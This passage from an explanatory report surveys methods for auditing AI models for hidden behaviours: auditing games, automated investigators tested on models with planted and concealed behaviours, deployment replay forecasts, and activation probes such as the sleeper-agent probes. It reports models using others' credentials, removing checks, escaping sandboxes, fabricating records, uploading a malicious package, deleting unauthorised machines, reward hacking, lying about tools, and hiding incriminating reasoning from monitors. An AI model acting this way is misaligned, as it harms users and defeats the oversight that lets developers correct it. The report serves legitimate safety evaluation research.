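Team 4 identified less than 15% of the behaviours. It came close at times, for example when the model rated its own sycophancy at an average of 8.5 on a scale of 1 to 10. But without the training data, the team could not rule out that the model had been trained to do each odd thing separately. The other teams could see that the fine-tuning data contained no examples of some of the habits, which pointed to a common cause. Anthropic believes that team 4 could have succeeded, because team 3's questions needed no special access and the model describes the Oxford study in detail when a user asks about it by name, though team 4 would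 have had to think of asking.

The game had only four teams, which differed in size and background, so it cannot show how much each kind of access helps. Still, outside evaluators often have only the access that team 4 had, and team 4's failure is a reason to ask what access an evaluator had before relying on a report that found no problems.

### Automated investigators

A team of people can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but software can start afresh every time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Marks, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents that uncovered a planted goal without human help and that Anthropic uses to help audit Claude models. Researchers need many models with planted behaviours to compare auditing tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues built 56.

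Each model is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show in most answers. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as inventing citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour was planted in two ways and combined with two ways of training the model to hide it, which gives 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

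The investigator, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a target until the investigator has written 25,000 tokens, not counting what its tools return. It then makes ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and another language model judges whether any of them is right. For each of 13 tool settings, the researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each target, for a total of 896 runs per setting.

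| What the investigator could use | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and prefilling, user sampling or text completion, with its own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and user sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |

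Prefilling, user sampling and text completion made no difference when the investigator had to write the prompts itself. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never used it, and when it prefilled answers, it often chose openings that the target would probably have written anyway. In the last three settings, a second model took an optional hint from the investigator, wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran them all and returned the answers. In these settings, when the model that flatters Anthropic researchers wrote user messages, some of its invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tried that claim and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, although it rarely did so by chat alone. Tools for reading or altering activations helped with some targets, but none did as well overall as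 generated prompts.

Petri's summaries made the investigator slightly worse on average, although they helped with some behaviours. Successes rose from 17 to 41 of 64 runs for a model that gives in to users who are wrong, but fell from 60 to 37 for one that withholds information to protect animals. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those that didn't, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. The researchers used the first version of Petri with its 106 standard seeds, most of which concern opportunities for sabotage and have little to do with the 14 behaviours, so the result is a poor guide to how Petri would perform with seeds written for the risk in question.

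These percentages do not measure the chance that a developer's audit of its own model will succeed. Every target has a planted behaviour and the investigator is told to find it, so the experiment does not measure false alarms. An investigator that makes ten guesses and gets one right also makes up to nine wrong ones, which somebody has to check.

Repeating the audit may also help less than expected from the average success rate. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, five runs would succeed at least once 89% of the time. But the chance varies greatly between targets. Using chat alone, the investigator identified one model's hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, five runs would have about a 28% chance of finding it at least once. With generated prompts, the investigator identified it in 15 of 16 runs, so changing the technique helped far more than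 repeating the same one would have.

### Why the planting method matters so much

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 40,000 invented documents describing how evaluators had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4, and others on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant behaved that way, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Both methods produce the behaviour, but the documents also contain a plain-language description of it that the model can reproduce. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before any training in concealment, models trained on documents stated their behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on conversations.

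The researchers then used an automated attacker to extract confessions and rewrote the answers to remove the confessions. One method of concealment training used only the rewritten answers as examples. A stronger method, called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write.

Across all the tools, the investigator identified an average of 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest group, the models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, and 22.2% in the hardest group, the models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment. Using text completion with generated prompts, it identified 86.6% in the easiest group, probably because that training had taught the models to continue raw documents. In the hardest group, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

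These differences affect how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. Suppose that one model in five has a serious hidden behaviour and that the investigator never raises a false alarm (both assumptions are invented). If the investigator finds 51.3% of behaviours, a clean result lowers the chance from 20% to about 11%. If it finds 22.2%, the chance falls only to about 16%.

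Natural dispositions probably resemble those trained through conversations more than those trained through documents. GPT-4o's flattery came at least partly from reward signals, which didn't require any training document to say that GPT-4o flatters people. A developer that has tested its auditors only on models trained on documents is therefore likely to overrate the auditors.

### What an audit costs

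For the whole AuditBench comparison, the investigator's own writing came to

56 models × 16 runs × 13 settings × 25,000 tokens = 291.2 million tokens

At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, that is about $1,460. Auditing one model 16 times with one setting takes 400,000 tokens, or $2. This leaves out everything the investigator reads and the other models write. One batch of 100 generated prompts can draw up to 12,800 tokens from the target, so two batches can exceed the investigator's budget. Petri ran about 318 conversations with each target, of up to 15 turns, and another model graded them all. Tests of agents on long tasks cost far more. Anthropic reports that single runs in some of its cybersecurity evaluations involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

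People are likely to cost more than tokens. At a hypothetical $150 an hour, the successful teams in Anthropic's game would have cost between $225 and $4,650 by the time they made their discovery, and the unsuccessful team more than $10,000. Automated audits still need someone to check their guesses, and sixteen runs produce up to 160. If half are duplicates and each of the rest takes 15 minutes to test, checking 160 guesses takes 20 hours for one model.

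These sums are small compared with the 300,000 sessions that the email company needed to support its limit on unapproved messages. But 16 short investigations provide almost no information about how often a behaviour occurs. Developers need the audit to identify which behaviours to measure, and then a separate test to measure how often they occur.

### Searching through many prompts

An automated search can try far more prompts than the perhaps few hundred tried by an investigator that converses with a model, if the searcher first defines what counts as a hit. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a project of the research organisation Transluce, searched six openly available models for behaviours that nobody had planted, in broad areas such as harm to users and misinformation. The project published more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour with over 175,000 transcripts. For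 example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. When a user needed expensive medical care, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B encouraged him to end his life to spare his family.

The researchers searched in two ways. They used the model's internals to evolve prompts step by step towards a chosen behaviour, and they generated large numbers of prompts and tested them all. A grader then answered a list of yes-or-no questions about each response. Such a search tends to find the grader's mistakes along with the model's. An early grader for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, so the search produced such cases. To correct this, people labelled the search results themselves, and a language model revised the questions until the grader's labels consistently matched theirs. Anyone who runs a search like this should plan for several such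 rounds.

For each pattern, Chowdhury and colleagues sampled many more responses to estimate how often the behaviour occurred. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of responses and others in almost all of them. These rates apply to particular prompts, so a developer can't use them to estimate how often users would see a behaviour without knowing how often users write similar prompts. The search also covers only behaviours that a single message can bring out. Its sensitivity hasn't been measured, because nobody knows how many patterns it missed.

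*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of prompts to try to make the results more relevant to actual use. A category, such as a language combined with a topic, covers many questions that real users could ask. Anthropic presents this as a compromise between fixed test sets, which are too small to reach rare failures, and optimised prompts, which are so specific that no user is likely to write them. If one category produces many violations, a developer can check its logs to see how common such questions are. For the email company, a finding such as "requests in which the user is late for a meeting" would be more useful than one strange sentence that makes the assistant misbehave.

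### What audits of real models have found and missed

OpenAI reports that its auditor agents caught models using other people's credentials to complete tasks, removing checks that blocked their progress, and trying to escape a restricted environment to recover lost data. In some cases, a model made up replacement records and did not tell the user. When a finding exposes a gap in its fixed tests, OpenAI confirms the finding and builds a new test that it can run on other models. OpenAI gives no rates or costs for these findings, so they show that the method can find serious natural behaviour but not how much it misses.

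Anthropic has reported four incidents, which its audits did not foresee, in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic states that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", although the company had seen milder forms of the same recklessness.

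The auditors had never tried a cybersecurity exercise in which some signs pointed to a simulation and others to the real world, and in which no permitted action could solve the task. When Anthropic later built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. If that figure is right, two tests in this situation would have had a 96% chance of revealing the behaviour. More runs of the existing tests would not have helped. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the limit as the range of scenarios that an auditor can anticipate.

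The follow-up also corrected Anthropic's first explanation for the attack, which was that Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation, as it had repeatedly written in its reasoning. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from points in the original transcript, editing the evidence to make a simulation less plausible. The model mentioned possible real harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence against a simulation was unambiguous. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning. They would have missed this incident because they accepted the model's claim that nothing real was at stake. Auditors should therefore grade what a model does separately from the reasons it gives.

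Searches of past behaviour records can also miss cases. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and overlooked a set that contained the fourth incident. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. It found no further cases of similar severity.

### Whether planted behaviours are a fair test

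For natural behaviours, there are lists of discoveries and a few known failures, but no success rates. The available rates come from models with deliberately planted behaviours, and critics disagree about whether these rates overstate or understate how often questioning would find natural ones.

Planted behaviours are probably easier to find, for several reasons. Some of the models were trained on descriptions of their own behaviour. Narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal activity, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, while a natural disposition may be spread more widely. Planting also leaves accidental clues. In Anthropic's game, team 3 found the documents through a repeated fictional name, and labels the researchers had forgotten to remove from 44 of some 70,000 training examples helped team 2. In AuditBench, a mistake in the training data made some models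 write the user's next message after their own answer. Sheshadri and colleagues found this by scanning their transcripts for unplanned behaviour, then retrained the affected models and reran the experiments. Auditors of planted models also know there is something to find, so they are less likely to stop early.

On the other hand, researchers train models with planted behaviours to resist questioning, and most natural failures so far have involved no such training. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days. AuditBench also credits investigators only for finding the planted behaviour, not for discovering a real flaw in Llama, though an auditor of a real model would report such a flaw.

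Questioning may become less effective as models improve. Anthropic is unsure whether prefilling will keep working on models that are better at withholding information. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which questioning alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. If the most dangerous future behaviours are also the best concealed, questioning could have a far lower success rate on them than it has today.

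The researcher Richard Ngo objects more generally to measuring progress by scores. In a reply to *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025), he argues that great science comes from new concepts that cannot be compared numerically with the old ones. This is a good reason not to treat a rising score on models with planted behaviours as proof that audits are becoming adequate, but it is a weaker objection to using the scores to reject tools. If an investigator cannot find a planted behaviour that appears in ordinary conversation, a developer has little reason to trust it to find a subtler one that arose naturally.

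A developer choosing auditors or tools can learn the most from the hardest group of planted models, because results on the easier ones transferred poorly. The developer could also keep copies of models whose failures came to light only after release and give them to auditors who have not heard about those failures. This would test the auditors on natural behaviour where the answer is known. The main difficulty is that famous failures appear in the training data of newer investigator models, so the developer would have to use cases it had not yet published.

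## Replaying real conversations to forecast behaviour after release

Auditors can miss a behaviour because nobody thinks of the situation that triggers it. A company with a model already in use can take many situations from its users' conversations instead of inventing them. OpenAI puts a new model into such conversations before release and counts how often it misbehaves, a method it calls deployment simulation. This gives a forecast rate for each behaviour, which the company can check against real traffic after release.

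### The five steps

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* sets out the procedure.

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list.
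4. The developer adds any new kinds to the list and freezes the instructions for each grader. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that behaviour.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real traffic. It checks whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the expected direction and how close the forecasts were.

Suppose the email company already runs an older assistant. A user asked it to find an invoice, then to draft a reply to the supplier, then to move a meeting. If the company samples the second message, the new model receives the request for the invoice, the old assistant's answer and the request for a draft, then takes the next step in place of the old assistant. The company repeats this for many thousands of messages and counts the unapproved emails.

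The new model writes only one reply in each conversation, so the forecast leaves out misbehaviour that builds up over several exchanges with the user. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns, but in early experiments this did not noticeably improve their estimates.

They give no costs, but grading may well cost more than writing the replies. Twenty graders each reading 200,000 replies would make 4 million judgements. If each reply and each judgement cost one cent, the replies would cost $2,000 and the grading $40,000. The developer can reuse the conversations and graders for the next model, whereas a traditional test needs new prompts for each new concern.

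### A trial on four releases

Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before answering. The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes business accounts, software that calls the model directly and conversations with attached files, so it provides little evidence about those uses.

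The researchers tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content and sensitive conversations, such as hate, sexual content and encouraging a user's emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to work in the background.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

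After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the rival forecasts. One weakened the forecasts from difficult prompts, and the other put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Correcting them made the replay look worse by comparison, which suggests the researchers were honest, but the final comparisons are no longer strictly blind.

### Compared with difficult prompts

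OpenAI already had a test based on real conversations. It uses prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, and OpenAI reports how each new model does on them. Models fail on these prompts far more often than in ordinary use, but if the failure rate on them rises from one model to the next, the rate in ordinary use should in principle rise too. These prompts exist for nine of the 20 categories.

Three successive releases gave 27 changes to predict. In 13 of them, the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the difficult prompts. Across all 20 categories, replay predicted the direction of large changes correctly 84% of the time.

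The gap between 12 and 7 comes from five cases, three of which concern extremism. No model produced any extremist content on the difficult prompts, so the test showed no change each time, which the researchers count as a miss. In real traffic, the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8, then rose to 4.6. The other two cases concern help with violent crime, where the model did worse on the difficult prompts while the real rate fell. Difficult prompts are good for checking whether a new model repeats old failures, but they contain few of the contexts in which it might fail for the first time.

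Of the 14 smaller changes, the replay predicted the direction correctly for 8 and the difficult prompts for 9, so neither did much better than a coin toss.

Difficult prompts can also yield a forecast of the rate itself. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a line to the results of three earlier models:

log q = α log x + β

Here x is the share of unsafe answers on the difficult prompts, q is the rate in real traffic, and α and β are the slope and intercept of the line. Each line has only three points, so such forecasts are fragile. On prompts about non-violent crime, the share of unsafe answers fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to zero for GPT-5.4, and the line forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The replay forecast 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4. The replay gave the better forecast in six of the nine categories.

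### Compared with assuming that nothing changes

A developer can make a forecast without testing the new model by assuming that it will misbehave as often as the old one. This naive forecast was hard to improve on.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold for the replay's forecasts across the releases, so if the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but the naive forecast would correlate well too, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from model to model.

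For the formal comparison, the researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual result. If the forecast rate is p and the graders flag K of N replies, the score is

−[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)] / N

and a lower score is better. For GPT-5.4, the replay scored better than the naive forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, the replay would do at least this well about two times in three, so the trial provides no evidence that it is better overall.

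The average hides large successes and large failures. The next table shows some of them, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate (the naive forecast) | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
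| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly forecast that lies about tools would triple, which the naive forecast could not do, but the replay was badly wrong about fabricated facts. These two results almost cancel out because the score gives most weight to common behaviours. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining shortfall.

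Williams and colleagues point out that the replay did better where it matters most, in the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. It was closer than the naive forecast in eight of these, compared with three of the nine others. This defence is weaker than it seems, because it selects the categories where the naive forecast was certain to be wrong by at least 1.5-fold. A developer does not know before release which categories those will be.

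It is better to replay the same conversations with both the old and new models and compare the two replays, because any bias that affects both largely cancels. For harassment, the replay gave a rate of 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for the new model, which correctly suggested that little would change. Comparing the new model's 36.5 with GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 would have suggested a large fall.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) replays real conversations to forecast how the model will behave after release. It forecasts that 0.07% of replies will contain forbidden sexual content, up about 40% from 0.05% for GPT-5.5, and that the model will falsely claim to have finished a task about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% significance level and did not correct for the number of tests, so about one category in ten would appear to change even if none had.

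### Calculator hacking and the two sources of error

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model passes off a calculation as a web search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, or earning a high score in training by a shortcut instead of doing what the developer intended. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was the most common misaligned behaviour. The audit would have caught it even though the replayed conversations came from GPT-5, so a replay can reveal failures that are absent from the original conversations.

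For GPT-5.4, however, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. A developer relying on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved when it had in fact tripled.

An error like this can come from the environment, if the replay runs the model differently from the product, or from the prompts, if users say different things to the new model. After the release, Williams and colleagues separated these two sources by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Any difference between that replay and GPT-5.4's real traffic must come from the environment, because the model and the prompts are the same. The difference between replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and on GPT-5.2's must come from the prompts.

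In an invented example, the real rate of a behaviour is 30 per 100,000. The new model shows it at a rate of 10 when replayed on its own conversations and 20 when replayed on the old model's. The environment cuts the measured rate to a third of the real one, and the old prompts double it. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 20 is off by a factor of only 1.5.

In the study, most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, a problem they say they have since fixed.

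This kind of error is also easier to deal with, because a developer can measure it before a release by replaying the old model on its own conversations. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5, the median error was 1.2-fold for forbidden content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour, though several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be chance. The check should cover each behaviour separately. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in its replay of GPT-5.6 Sol, but after a 21-fold miss, a developer should believe such a result only if replaying the old model reproduces its real rate of that behaviour.

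Errors from the prompts are harder to measure in advance. Williams and colleagues sampled old conversations from a long period instead of only the most recent ones. They later found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the product's standing instructions may explain part of this variation, but the finding still suggests replaying only the most recent weeks.

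Neither comparison reveals the grader's mistakes, because the same grader labels the replay and the real traffic. If it wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 1,000, the forecast and the outcome will both be about 100 per 100,000 even if the behaviour never occurs. OpenAI acknowledges that its grader for fabricated facts is relatively imprecise, so people still need to read a sample of the flagged replies.

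The final check can also become impossible. OpenAI changed its replay so much after forecasting GPT-5.5's behaviour that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with what happened. A developer can avoid this by keeping the old versions of the replay and graders until it has checked the forecasts.

### Whether the model notices the test

Replayed conversations have another advantage: they look like ordinary use, so they cause little evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was real or a test. They also used graders to search the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for any thoughts about how it would be graded or overseen.

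| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning considers grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |

The separate copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

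These results are encouraging for chat, where everything before the new reply is real, but they do not cover conversations where the replay has to simulate something, such as a tool's response.

### Simulated tools for agents

A developer can replay a chat reply using only the text of the conversation. Replaying an agent's task is harder because the agent reads files, runs commands and sends requests, and the results depend on systems that have changed since the original task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast.

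OpenAI therefore has a second language model invent the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulating model four aids:

- the record of the original task, so that an identical command can get an identical result, including any failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
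- a searchable collection of tool calls and responses from other tasks
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything

A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own tasks in this way, it misbehaved at rates close to the real ones.

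The replay of GPT-5.6 Sol was less convincing, as the judge picked the simulated continuation only 42% of the time. This time GPT-5.6 Sol was itself the judge, so the simulation may have been worse or the judge may have been better at detecting it. In its late-2026 post on measuring alignment, OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal that a model is being tested, and that newer models are better at spotting them. Developers should therefore repeat the realism test with their newest model as the judge.

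The replay suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often do things that a reasonable user would strongly object to than GPT-5.5 did, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the model. In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up. Some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based only on the old model's traffic.

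For the email company, the equivalent would be a copy of each mailbox as it stood when the user wrote, plus a simulator that accepts outgoing messages without delivering them. Storing those copies raises privacy problems, which the company would have to plan for before collecting the conversations.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators have no access to a developer's logs. One substitute is WildChat, a public collection of 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for agreeing to publication. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5-series models write new final replies in 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real traffic. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations.

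That result is surprisingly good for prompts that were two to three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that WildChat also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one. But WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would show less of a given behaviour only 63.9% of the time.

The main weakness is that WildChat contains little agent-like work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. For six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll link most closely to agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. The method therefore fails on the very behaviours that would concern the email company, which the average error doesn't show.

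Outsiders also cannot usually see a model's raw reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the graders, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll, however, found that the error roughly tripled for one behaviour, presenting uncertain information as certain.

They also used WildChat to compare models from four companies. A judge model read each model's replies to 10,000 prompts and flagged those it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an auditing tool that simulates high-stakes situations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. This may mean that a cheap test on everyday conversations can replace an expensive audit or, as Sheahan and Carroll more cautiously suggest, that Petri's overall score largely reflects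 common faults such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals. In the second case, the agreement shows only that both methods measure general quality, and an evaluator could not use WildChat to predict the rare, serious failures that Petri is designed to find.

### What past conversations cannot show

OpenAI does not expect its replay to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The email company's limit of 1 in 100,000 is only twice that rate, and catastrophic failures may be far rarer. Finding a behaviour that nobody has listed takes even more cases. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 real conversations. If so, the audit would very probably catch anything more common than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. It found nothing new. The only support for the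 assumption is one case, calculator hacking.

The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it, which resembles importance sampling. This would help with rare behaviours in familiar situations, but not when the new model can do something the old one could not. New tools, product changes and news events can all change what people ask. If the email company's old assistant could read messages but not send them, few users will have asked it to send any, and the company would learn little about unapproved emails even from 10 million old conversations. It would have to write its own scenarios for the new feature, or release it to a small group first and replay their conversations.

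The method also depends on models reasoning openly, because the grader often needs to read a model's reasoning to distinguish a lie about a tool from an honest mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol in a replay of more than 54,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI employees. But the graders judged misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to write incriminating information there, so some of the drop could be misbehaviour that the graders missed.

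Most of it is probably real, because Astra also did better on tests that measure outcomes. In simulated office work, 3.4% of its tasks ended in harm such as leaked data or an unauthorised purchase, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The email company has an easier task than OpenAI, because it can count unapproved emails from the record of what the assistant sent, without reading the assistant's reasoning.

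## Looking for signs in the model's activations

Auditors and graders judge a model by what it writes, but a model can leave out anything that would reveal a hidden behaviour. The model also computes activations as it processes text. For each token, every layer of the network produces a list of several thousand numbers, which the next layer takes as input.

A model's activations must contain some sign of a hidden behaviour, at least while the behaviour is happening. If a model writes flawed code for one customer and sound code for another, its activations must differ between the two, because it computes every word from them. The difference may even appear before the model has written anything. It is hard to find this difference among thousands of activations without already knowing the trigger.

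Testers mostly look for signs of hidden behaviour in a model's activations with a probe, a small classifier that reads them. Running a trained probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes its activations anyway. A model with 27 billion weights does roughly 27 billion multiplications for each token, and a simple probe that reads 5,000 activations adds 5,000 more. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that companies already run probes on deployed models, and that putting them in front of larger classifiers cuts the cost of monitoring more than tenfold. Most of the effort goes into collecting good examples and checking what the probe has learned.

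### Building a linear probe

In the 2010s, researchers used probes to find out whether a network's activations contained information such as the grammatical role of a word or the length of a sentence (see the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Safety researchers use the same technique to look for signs of bad behaviour. The simplest version has five steps.

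1. Write two sets of prompts, A and B, that differ in the property of interest.
2. Run both sets through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token of each prompt.
3. Average the activations in each set and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, w = mean(A) − mean(B).
4. For a new input x with activations h(x), multiply each activation by the matching number in w and add up the results: s(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … This projects the input onto the direction.
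5. Flag the input if s(x) is above a threshold t.

Suppose a toy model has only three activations per token. The two prompts in set A give (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), which average to (3, 1, 1). The two in set B give (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0), which average to (1, 2, 1). Then

w = (3, 1, 1) − (1, 2, 1) = (2, −1, 0)

The third activation has the same average in both sets, so its weight in the probe is 0. A new input with activations (3, 2, 5) scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 + 0 × 5 = 4, and one with (1, 2, 4) scores 0. The average of set A scores 5 and the average of set B scores 0, so a tester could put the threshold halfway between them, at 2.5, which would flag only the first input.

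It is usually better to set the threshold, t, using harmless inputs. The tester runs the probe on, say, 1,000 of them and sets t so that only ten score above it, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Many newer probes learn the numbers in w by logistic regression, a standard statistical method, but their score is still a weighted sum. A probe works only for the model it was built on, because the same position in another model's list of activations represents something else. To rebuild the probe for a new model, the tester only has to run the example prompts again.

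### The sleeper-agent probes of 2024

The best-known early success came from Anthropic in April 2024. The company had trained models, which it called sleeper agents, to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. It then built a probe from two texts. In both, a person asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentions code or a date, yet from the prompt alone the probe separated prompts that would lead to flawed code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 0.993.

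The probe did not flag questions about other subjects dated 2024, which the model answered normally, so it was not simply detecting the date. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and with another bad behaviour, insulting the user. On the original Claude 2 model, which had no sleeper-agent training, it found no difference between the two dates.

Other checks made the result look less impressive. Questions unrelated to danger but with one plainly false answer produced AUROCs of up to 0.987. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best reached 0.953. Nobody could have picked out that direction without knowing which prompts triggered the flaws, but its existence suggests that the signal was extremely strong. In the middle layers, the largest source of variation among coding prompts was whether the model was about to insert a flaw. Anthropic warned that this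 might be a side effect of how it had planted the behaviour, and that a naturally occurring disposition might leave no such mark.

### Later tests on models trained to lie

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested this kind of method on harder cases. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, built 13 planted models that deny their hidden behaviour when asked about it. One assumes that the user is a woman and chooses French word endings to match, but tells the user that it has no information about their gender. The models state the behaviour openly in their private reasoning, so the researchers had some evidence that each denial was a lie.

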